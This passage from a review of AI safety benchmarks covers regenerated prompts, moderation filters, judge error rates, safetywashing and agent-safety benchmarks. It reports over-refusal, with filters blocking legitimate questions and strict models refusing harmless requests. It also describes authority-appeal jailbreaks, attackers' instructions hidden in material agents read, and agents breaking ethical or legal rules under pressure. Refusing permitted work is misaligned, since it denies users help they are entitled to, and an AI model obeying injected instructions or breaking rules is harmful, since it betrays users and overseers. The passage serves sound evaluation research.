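A benchmark can also replace its prompts regularly. *AIR-Bench Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) does this for AIR-Bench 2024. For each risk category, GPT-5.4-mini writes eight prompts, each in the style of a randomly chosen invented person. A larger model, GPT-5.4, checks them for unclear intent, vagueness, repetition and unnatural wording, and GPT-5.4-mini revises them once or twice. A filter removes words such as "fictional" that make a request look safer. A human reviewer then picks the best five, or the program keeps the first five. Next, GPT-5.4-mini adds a simple jailbreak by writing a second version of each prompt that opens with an appeal to authority, and a third model translates the prompts into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. The system also searches 16 government and policy sources for new rules, and has added 21 risk categories, such as theft of a model's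 weights, to the original 314.

Naphade and colleagues tested 14 models on 2,680 of these prompts, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. Two models scored a perfect 1.00, but this had little to do with their own behaviour. The other twelve ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The comparison with AIR-Bench 2024 used English prompts and the same judge on both sides. Scores on the new prompts were 0.06 lower on average across all 14 models. DeepSeek V3.2 (from 0.69 to 0.49) and Kimi K2 (from 0.81 to 0.62) dropped the most, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B scored slightly higher. The old prompts had not saturated for these twelve models, which still ranged from 0.30 to 0.90 on them. Of the 66 pairs among the twelve, 15 switched order on the new prompts, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.55. Some of these switches are probably noise, because five models scored between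 0.61 and 0.65 on the new prompts and each score has a standard error of up to about 0.02.

Kimi K2's drop is too large to be noise, and the new categories can't explain it because they make up only 6% of the sample. Tuning or contamination would produce such a drop, but so would a weakness against natural wording or appeals to authority. Regeneration also makes the benchmark depend on the models that write it. Here one small model writes, revises and judges, and Naphade and colleagues acknowledge that using a single judge may have introduced bias.

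### When a filter takes the test

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received the only two perfect scores in AIR-Bench Live. According to Naphade and colleagues, the providers' moderation systems blocked every prompt before it reached either model, so the scores measure the filters and not how the models would have answered. The filters even blocked requests for advice in heavily regulated industries, a category in which eight of the other twelve models scored 0.11 or lower. Filters this strict may also block many legitimate questions, but the study did not measure this.

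A single score can't represent both the safety of a model and the safety of a filtered service. If a filter stops 90% of harmful prompts and the model behind it gives harmful answers to 40% of the rest, the service scores 0.96. An unfiltered model that gives harmful answers to 4% of the prompts gets the same score. The two are equally safe when used as tested, but if the filter fails or an attacker gets around it, the filtered model could be ten times as likely as the unfiltered one to give a harmful answer.

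Some testers evaluate a model alone, while others include the safeguards around it. OpenAI runs its main content tests on GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards used in deployment, because it wants the underlying model to meet its standard. Ghosh and colleagues tested whole systems, and warn that some of those they accessed through a developer's servers may have had additional safeguards. Ranking the two kinds of result together is unfair to open-weight models, since testers often run them without a filter.

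### Automatic rewording

Automatic rewording changes the form of each test item but keeps its subject, and it takes less work than writing new prompts. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies it to safety tests for models that read both images and text. It changes the text by replacing words, paraphrasing, adding descriptions, introducing typing errors or mixing languages, and it flips, recolours, edits or regenerates the images. A second model checks that the meaning is unchanged. On MLLMGuard, an existing safety test, all 17 models did 2.8 to 17.6 percentage points worse on one of the two main measures.

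The paper presents this as progress against leaked test data, but lower scores alone can't establish that. Typing errors and mixed languages can also get around safety training, so the new items may just be harder. GSM1K could support a claim about contamination because its designers tried to keep the difficulty the same. Rewording can also change the correct answer. If it hides the intent behind a harmful request well enough, the request becomes ambiguous, and a good model might reasonably answer it.

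### Why keep fixed prompts at all?

Every change to the prompts makes scores harder to compare. Anthropic notes that its results for earlier models differ from those in previous system cards because it has added prompts and languages. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones because policies, judges and datasets have changed. Both companies rerun some older models on the current tests, but outsiders can't do the same without the prompts. With a fixed public set, anyone can rerun a published result, look for faulty items and test a new model under the same conditions years later.

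New prompts can also favour new models. OpenAI built its harder set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and its attacker models wrote the fixed jailbreaks to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it expected older models to score lower on those jailbreaks. Part of the newer model's lead therefore comes from how OpenAI chose the prompts.

Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable set of "anchor" items with hidden items that the designers refresh in dated releases, and adding periodic human checks. Suppose the 2026 edition of a benchmark has 300 anchors and 300 fresh prompts, and the 2027 edition keeps the anchors and replaces the rest. In 2026, model X scores 0.90 on the anchors and 0.80 on the fresh prompts. In 2027, model Y scores 0.90 and 0.70. Either the new prompts are harder, or Y is less safe and its developer tuned it to the anchors.

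Running X on the 2027 prompts would help show whether they are harder. If X also scores about 0.70, the new prompts are harder and the two models are about equally safe. If X still scores 0.80, the prompts are no harder, and Y's score on the anchors makes it look safer than it is. This check requires an unchanged copy of X, so each edition should include some models whose weights the testers can store. The anchors should also range from easy to hard, because prompts that every model refuses would be saturated from the start. Designers can publish the fresh prompts after retiring them so that outsiders can check them.

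Splitting the benchmark this way reduces its precision. With 300 fresh prompts per edition, the ten-point gap between X and Y is about 2.8 times its standard error, but a three-point gap would be smaller than one standard error.

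## How much does the score depend on the judge?

Two testers can get the same answers from the same model and still publish different scores because their judges label the answers differently. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues labelled answers with their own classifier, built on Llama 2 13B, while the HELM Safety ranking uses a different judge for the same harmful behaviours. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the results page for AILuminate, lists judge errors among the sources of "substantial uncertainty" in the scores.

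### How a model judge works

A model judge's instructions usually define harm and list the allowed labels, and they may include graded examples. For AIR-Bench 2024, Zeng and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions by hand, and GPT-4o used them as patterns to write instructions for all 314 risk categories. People then checked GPT-4o's versions and edited about 30% of them. GPT-4o also did the judging. Other testers use a smaller model, such as Llama Guard, trained only to recognise harmful text.

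When the judge labels a harmful answer safe (a false negative), the model looks safer than it is. When the judge labels a safe answer harmful (a false positive), the model looks more dangerous than it is.

### How errors move a score

Let θ be the true harmful rate, meaning the share of answers that careful people would call harmful. Let m be the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then on average

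reported rate = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f.

Suppose the judge misses 30% of harmful answers and flags 5% of safe ones. It would report a harmful rate of 11.5% (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05) for a model whose true rate is 10%, and 24.5% (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.05) for a model whose true rate is 30%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 20 points to 13. This judge multiplies every gap between models by 1 − m − f, where m is the share of harmful answers it misses and f is the share of safe answers it flags. This factor, known as Youden's J, is 0.65 here.

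*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's errors make low harmful rates look too high, because there are many safe answers to mislabel, and high rates look too low. With the error rates above, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true harmful rate of f/(m + f), or about 14%. Harmful rates on saturated benchmarks are well below that. If a model's true harmful rate is 1%, the same judge reports about 5.7%, and roughly seven of every eight answers it flags are harmless.

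Lee and colleagues reverse the formula to recover the true rate:

θ = (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

For the first model this gives 0.065/0.65, or 10%. Testers have to estimate m and f from human-labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. With 400 test prompts and human labels for 100 harmful and 100 safe answers, the corrected rate is 10% give or take about 8 points. If the testers do the same for each model, a gap between 10% and 30% is still more than three times its standard error. A gap between 10% and 15% is smaller than its standard error, so chance could easily produce it.

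### When the judge errs more on one model than another

These examples assume that the judge has the same error rates on every model, so the reported order is right on average even though the gaps are too small. This is a strong assumption, because models write differently and writing style affects judges' verdicts.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that safety judges can change their verdicts when only the style of an answer changes. They had a language model rewrite 100 human-labelled answers, half harmful and half safe, as bullet points, as formal news or as a story without changing the content. A human annotator relabelled the rewritten answers and agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. Four widely used safety judges were less consistent. HarmBench's classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% in story form, while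 Google's ShieldGemma missed 50% and 70%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful answers in story form but flagged more safe ones. Bullet points made little difference to any judge.

A shift of this size can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A writes plainly and has a true harmful rate of 20%, while model B writes in a storytelling style and has a true rate of 30%. With the error rates that Eiras and colleagues measured for HarmBench's classifier, A's reported rate would be 35% and B's would be 29%. This example is extreme because few models answer everything in a storytelling style. Each error rate also comes from only 50 answers.

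Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that model judges reversed the ranking of two models in real data, although on a test of knowledge rather than safety. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two model judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, because both were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 33 and 22 points. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points, so neither correction fully made up for the poor judges.

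### Twelve wordings of one instruction

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. Six models each answered 400 HarmBench requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer under 12 prompts, all with the same definition of harm. The prompts varied in whether they asked for a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

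| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

Most of the variation came from wording alone. In one case, the system prompt changed from "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" to "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level", which describes the same task. With this change, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate rose from 21.1% to 35.1%.

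The rankings varied less across prompts than the rates did. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings from any two prompts was 0.89, and DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under all twelve. Most reversals were among models in the middle. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times, and in 84% of the resamples GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed order between at least two prompts. GLM-5 looked worse by 2 to 7 points under the claim-by-claim prompts, while the two were within 2 points of each other under the other prompts. Zhang also calls MiniMax M2's position as the safest model stable, but the model swapped places with GPT-4.1 in about half of the resamples.

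Copyright requests caused much of the variation between judge prompts. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, while every other category moved by 5.4 points or less and harassment didn't move. Copyright makes up a quarter of the 400 requests, so this change moves the overall rate by about 10 points, compared with a change of about 12 points in the six models' average rate between the most lenient prompt and the strictest. People also disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. Reporting copyright separately would probably make the score for the rest much more stable.

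Zhang had no human labels, so the study measures how much the prompts disagree but can't identify the most accurate one. The judge was also one of the six models under test, and any leniency towards its own answers would affect the middle of the ranking. In a supplementary comparison of three judge models, average tau fell to 0.74, but each judge model received different prompts, so the effects of model and prompt can't be separated.

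### How often judges agree with people

Benchmark designers usually defend a judge by reporting its agreement with human labels. Raw agreement is misleading when most answers are safe, because two judges who call almost everything safe will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two judges agree on a share p of the answers, and would agree on a share e by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

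kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares two judges from different companies on 250 answers to prompts that contained no jailbreaks. The judges agreed on 95.2% of the answers, and flagged 21 and 19 as unsafe. Chance alone would give 85.3% agreement, so kappa is 0.67. These figures imply that both judges flagged 14 answers and only one judge flagged another 12. The judges therefore gave nearly the same overall unsafe rate but disagreed about almost half of the 26 answers that either one flagged. A human annotator agreed more closely with the main judge, with a kappa of 0.86 on 185 answers.

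Zeng and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.86 for AIR-Bench's own judge. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) compared their automated judge's labels for 200 AIR-Bench answers with labels that one of them had assigned blind, and got a kappa of 0.60. Their judge missed 24% of the harmful answers, and their figures imply that it flagged about 16% of the harmless ones as harmful. The two checks used different answers and labelling schemes, so the lower kappa doesn't refute the higher one, but it does mean that a benchmark's published agreement figure may not apply to a later user's set-up.

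Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026), six judges assessed GPT-4o-mini's answers to 356 questions. They were fairly consistent about violence and crime, and much less so about financial advice and automated decisions. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the financial advice unsafe, on the grounds that a model should not give such advice at all. Another judge, Command A, gave a financial advice answer and its translations the same safety label 98.7% of the time, but the chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 because Command A labelled nearly everything the same way.

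### An audit of flagged answers

Judges do worst on the answers that jailbreak tests produce. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Leo Schwinn and colleagues sent 100 randomly chosen HarmBench requests to four open-weight models, both unmodified and with four automated attacks. One judge screened all the answers, and people labelled only those it flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers and paid annotators through Labelbox to label another 4,272, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 or more counted as harmful. They then compared four other judges with the human labels on 2,746 of the answers. Half of these were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

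The judges were right only slightly more often than that. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answer. For unmodified requests, HarmBench's classifier was right about 45% of the time on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on answers from Gemma 27B. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't help. Averaging several judges didn't help either, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

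This result is easy to overstate because the audit left out every answer that the first judge considered safe. Most of those were probably plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are obvious refusals, and a judge labels all of those correctly but only 55 of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but the attack success rate depends almost entirely on the 100 difficult answers. The audit also can't estimate how many harmful answers the first judge missed.

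To correct for the judge's mistakes, Schwinn and colleagues suggest having people label a sample of the flagged answers, then multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. That attack tries many variations of each request, and testers normally count a success if the judge flags any one answer. A judge that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. Schwinn and colleagues therefore also advise collecting several flagged answers per request before concluding that an attack worked.

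They also released two datasets. JudgeStressTest has 971 answers that at most one of the judges labelled correctly, for testing new judges. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. It has two weaknesses as a replacement for HarmBench. The 70% is probably optimistic, because the requests were selected using the same labels that were used to calculate the accuracy. ReliableBench also covers fewer harms, because it drops the other 59 requests for a reason unrelated to how much those harms matter.

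### Answers that are neither safe nor harmful

Many judges have a middle label, and testers have to decide how to score it. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, studied this with 26 small models, from 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on five benchmark suites. Four of the suites use the labels 0 for harmful, 0.5 for ambiguous and 1 for safe, though for one of them the researchers had to convert the judge's probabilities into these labels. They report each model's rates of harmful completions, ambiguous answers and safe refusals.

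The choice makes a large difference when ambiguous answers are common. In their AIR-Bench results, OPT-125M, an old and very weak model, gave 11% harmful answers, 81% ambiguous answers and 8% refusals. Qwen 2.5 3B gave 47% harmful answers, 8% ambiguous answers and 44% refusals, and Gemma 2 2B gave 24%, 17% and 59%.

| Treatment of ambiguous answers | OPT-125M | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
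| Count as harmful (0) | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Count as half safe (0.5) | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Leave out | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Count as safe (1) | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

Gemma ranks above Qwen in every row, but OPT-125M can rank first or last. With the usual 0.5, OPT-125M ties with Qwen, although the two models behaved very differently.

How to count the middle label depends partly on the benchmark, because the label has different meanings. In HarmBench it covers answers that neither comply nor explicitly refuse, so counting them as safe makes sense if the question is whether an attacker got help. In AIR-Bench it can also include partial help. Shaik and colleagues found more ambiguous labels when models wrote poor or incoherent text, and far fewer among larger models on AIR-Bench, so the problem mainly affects weak models.

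They also compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 405B as judges for 16 of the models. On HarmBench, the two gave opposite verdicts on only 4% of answers, and most disagreements involved the ambiguous label. Changing how ambiguous answers counted moved a model's rank by an average of 7.4 places with GPT-4o's labels and 4.5 with Llama's. On Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short, blunt requests, the same change moved ranks by about one place, but the judges gave opposite verdicts on 11% of answers, so a judge can be unreliable even when few labels are ambiguous.

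Shaik and colleagues propose multiplying the average score by the share of unambiguous answers. This penalises ambiguity but combines it with harm in a single number. On HarmBench, GPT-2 Small gets a lower adjusted score than Danube2 1.8B (0.08 against 0.21), although it gave harmful answers 1% of the time and Danube2 51%. Publishing the three rates side by side is clearer.

### What a benchmark should publish about its judge

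Benchmark developers should name the exact judge model and publish its full instructions, as Zhang recommends, and report the range of scores under several reasonable wordings of those instructions. Publishing the definition of harm is not enough, because a judge may not follow it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they seldom changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their own.

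Researchers should use human labels to estimate how often a judge misses violations and how often it wrongly flags compliant answers, with confidence intervals for each harm category and each model they compare. A single agreement figure doesn't show which error is more common. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of respect for human rights, the judge Fanar missed 5 to 20 violations for every compliant answer it wrongly flagged, while another judge wrongly flagged answers more often than it missed violations. The two could agree with people about equally often and still give very different scores.

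Human labels contain errors too. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers rechecked all 84 answers on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and sided with the judge in 18 cases. The leaderboard publishes the error rates that resulted from this review by domain with 95% intervals, which few benchmarks do. But rechecking just the disagreements can only make the judge look better, since it never finds answers that the judge and the person both got wrong. Designers should put a random sample of the agreements through the same review. They should also report how often people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), which used 80 examples and three human annotators, judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. When that happens, human labels can't show whether one judge is better than another.

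Even AILuminate, which keeps its judge secret, could publish the judge's error rates. The labelling needed to measure them is affordable. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough to estimate a model's true rate to within 5 percentage points, even with a judge that accepts 30% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones. If the judge's error rates differ between models, the testers need a separate set of labels for each model.

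## Do safety benchmarks agree, or do they measure general capability?

A benchmark can have realistic prompts and an accurate judge and still measure something other than its name suggests. Researchers check for this by comparing models' scores on it with the same models' scores on other tests. If its scores mostly follow the models' general ability, it adds little to what capability tests already show. If two benchmarks for the same kind of safety rank models differently, neither can replace the other.

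### Safety scores that follow capability

When scores on a safety benchmark rise with general capability, a company can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how many safety benchmarks allow this.

They first needed a single number for general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then found the weighting of the columns along which the models differ most. This set of weights is the first principal component, PC₁, and a model's capability score is its weighted total:

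capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

The score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models and 10 benchmarks, where one factor accounted for 75%. Ren and colleagues then computed, for each safety benchmark,

capabilities correlation = Spearman's rho between the models' capability scores and their safety scores,

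after reversing some scores so that higher always meant safer. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82, and the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 0.40 as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
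| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Social bias, where the text settles the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| GCG attacks on HarmBench | Resistance to automated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias, where the text leaves the answer open | −0.37 |
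| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing" concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with general capability and training compute. It also found that verbal arguments about what a benchmark measures were a poor guide to its correlation with capability, so it recommended that every new safety benchmark report that correlation.

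A safety metric can correlate with general capability because of how it combines errors. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration is often measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, because the score also depends on accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

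A high correlation with capability matters more for some uses of a safety score than for others. Ren and colleagues wanted to identify research that improves safety beyond what larger models bring anyway, so a benchmark that rises with capability would lead them to credit the wrong work. But a hospital choosing a chatbot should prefer more capable models if they really do repeat fewer medical myths, whatever caused the improvement.

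Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't show whether a benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation of about zero. Strong negative correlations need care too. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP safe from safetywashing because scaling up a model worsens its score, but ranking models by WMDP nearly reverses their capability ranking.

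The capability score itself has weaknesses. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant component in such data largely stands in for model size. A safety score might then follow it because large models come from companies that also spend more on safety training, and not because capability produces safe answers. The correlation also depends on how widely the models vary. The panel ran from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. If a benchmark correlates with capability at r across a broad panel, a group of models with only a share u of that spread in capability would show roughly

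r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

Suppose a benchmark's correlation with capability is r = 0.80 across all models, and the standard deviation of capability among the few models a buyer is considering is 0.3 times that of the full set (u = 0.3). The correlation among those few is then r′ = 0.37. A benchmark could therefore follow capability closely across all models and still measure something fairly distinct from capability among the few the buyer is considering.

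### Grouping 56 benchmarks by concept

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked more broadly whether benchmarks with the same stated purpose agree with each other, and whether they agree less with benchmarks that have a different purpose. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which took about 1,050 hours on high-end GPUs.

Their approach adapts the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Suppose researchers test two traits, reasoning and refusal, each once with multiple-choice questions and once with free answers. The two reasoning tests should agree strongly although their formats differ, and so should the two refusal tests. The two multiple-choice tests should agree less, since they have only the format in common. If they agree more, the scores depend heavily on the format.

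Existing benchmarks weren't designed together, so they don't form such a grid. Desai and colleagues instead took a short phrase from each benchmark's original paper describing what the benchmark is meant to measure, and grouped similar phrases under one label, the "assigned concept". For example, SG-Bench's judgement task is described as testing "safety discrimination capabilities" and Aegis as a "content safety" dataset, so they put both under safety detection. The 17 capability benchmarks fell under four concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation), and the 39 safety benchmarks under seven (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour).

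Some groups contain only loosely related benchmarks. "Unsafe behaviour" combines WMDP's exam questions about weapons with questions about flattery and about advanced AI risks, and there is little reason to expect their scores to agree. WMDP scores in this study also reflect both knowledge and refusal, because each refusal counted as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions.

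Before comparing rankings, Desai and colleagues removed eight benchmarks. Four were saturated, meaning the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the score range. The other four ranked models by whether they followed the answer format. In bAbI, for example, the instructions asked for a single word, but 52 questions about routes had two-word answers, such as "west north". On those questions, 47 models scored zero. The researchers found the four format-dependent benchmarks by comparing their rankings with HELM's, using only three models that both projects had tested. With three models and no ties, Spearman's rho can take just four values, so this check could miss subtler faults.

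### How well the benchmarks agreed

Desai and colleagues calculated Spearman's rho for all 1,128 pairs of the remaining 48 benchmarks and averaged the results by concept. Capability benchmarks labelled with the same concept agreed consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not, and many correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were near or below zero. The average correlation within a concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among newer ones, so old, weak models did not cause it.

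Among the capability benchmarks, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, which suggests that the two kinds don't measure separate abilities. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to benchmarks of other safety concepts. But the average difference in the size of the correlations was only 0.04, so this is weak evidence that these safety benchmarks measure capability rather than safety.

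Rankings compress a thousand answers into one position, so the researchers also examined individual items with item response theory. They used its simplest model, in which the chance that a model with trait θ gets an item of difficulty b right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item with b = 0 correctly and a 27% chance on one with b = 2. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and predicted them twice, once with a single trait value per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate value for each benchmark. They judged the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. If two values predict much better than one, the benchmarks probably measure different things.

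| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Capability, same concept | 0.012 |
| Ethics with capability | 0.012 |
| Safety, same concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal with refusal | 0.021 |
| Over-refusal with over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gains are small on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, but they follow the same pattern as the rankings. The published confidence intervals are very narrow because they account only for the choice of items. A different selection of benchmarks might change the averages much more than these intervals suggest. The two analyses conflict for some pairs of benchmarks. CALM, a bias benchmark, and EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark, ranked models fairly similarly (0.57), yet using separate traits improved the predictions by 0.063.

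The clearest pattern among the safety benchmarks was that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, where higher is better on both, had an average correlation of −0.42. The correlation was −0.51 for the older models and −0.30 for the newer ones, so the trade-off may be weakening, although each half has fewer than 30 models.

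The item-level gain of 0.062 does not prove that refusal and over-refusal are separate traits, because the one-trait version can't represent a single trait, such as strictness, that helps on harmful prompts and hurts on harmless ones. It assumes that a higher trait value improves results on every item. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found such a trait in the results of 134 models on eight benchmarks, with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test refusal, at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, at the other.

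### Does format matter more than concept?

Desai and colleagues next asked whether benchmarks with the same scoring format agree more than benchmarks with the same concept. For each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, they regressed the pair's correlation on whether the two had the same concept and whether they had the same format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, or free answers graded by a model judge). Because each benchmark appears in several pairs, they used a Mantel test, which obtains p-values by shuffling the benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a model judge or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

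The second result is weaker than it looks. Every refusal benchmark in this comparison except SG-Bench's multiple-choice task used a model judge, and no reasoning or comprehension benchmark did. Sharing a format is therefore nearly the same as sharing a topic (refusal or capability), and capability benchmarks agree with each other anyway. Swapping one general-purpose judge for another didn't change the result, but that doesn't separate format from topic. SG-Bench's multiple-choice task does support the researchers' reading, since it grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests.

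The bias benchmarks give better evidence. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender-bias tests from different benchmarks should agree more than a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher for tests from the same benchmark. A model that stereotypes one group may well stereotype others, which could explain the agreement within a benchmark but not why different tests of gender bias agree so poorly.

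### A bias benchmark that behaves like a reasoning test

To check whether a single benchmark carries the wrong label, Desai and colleagues calculated

relabelling statistic = mean |ρ| with benchmarks of the proposed concept − mean |ρ| with benchmarks of its current concept.

A positive value favours the new label. The test was applied to accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly.

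BBQ accuracy was closer to the reasoning benchmarks than to the other bias benchmarks, with a statistic of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A fairness test in which models guess from personal details whether someone earns over $50,000 was closer to the knowledge benchmarks than to the bias benchmarks, with a statistic of 0.14. Its link to knowledge was negative, perhaps because a model that knows more about real inequality produces larger gaps between groups. OR-Bench, the over-refusal test, passed, with strongly negative values for every capability label.

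BBQ accuracy averages ambiguous questions, like the one about the gym, with questions in which the text gives the answer. Ren and colleagues found that only accuracy on the second kind rises with capability. The overlap with reasoning therefore probably comes mainly from the unambiguous questions, although Desai and colleagues use an ambiguous one to explain it. The distinction matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark from their collection that the companies reported when releasing GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reporting the two kinds of question separately would remove much of the problem without extra testing.

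The test compares a benchmark with other benchmarks, and the bias benchmarks agree so poorly with each other that a benchmark might look closer to almost any group whose members do agree. A positive result is therefore a reason to examine the items, as the researchers did, but it does not establish what the benchmark measures. The researchers released all the scores, so a developer could run a new benchmark on some of the same models and apply the test with little extra work.

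### Two audits of agent-safety benchmarks

Agents are models that act through tools, such as email or a web browser, and their safety benchmarks seem to agree even less. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on four of them. AgentHarm asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent hide an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench puts the agent under pressure to reach a target by breaking ethical or legal rules. These are the rates of unsafe behaviour for five of the models:

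| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

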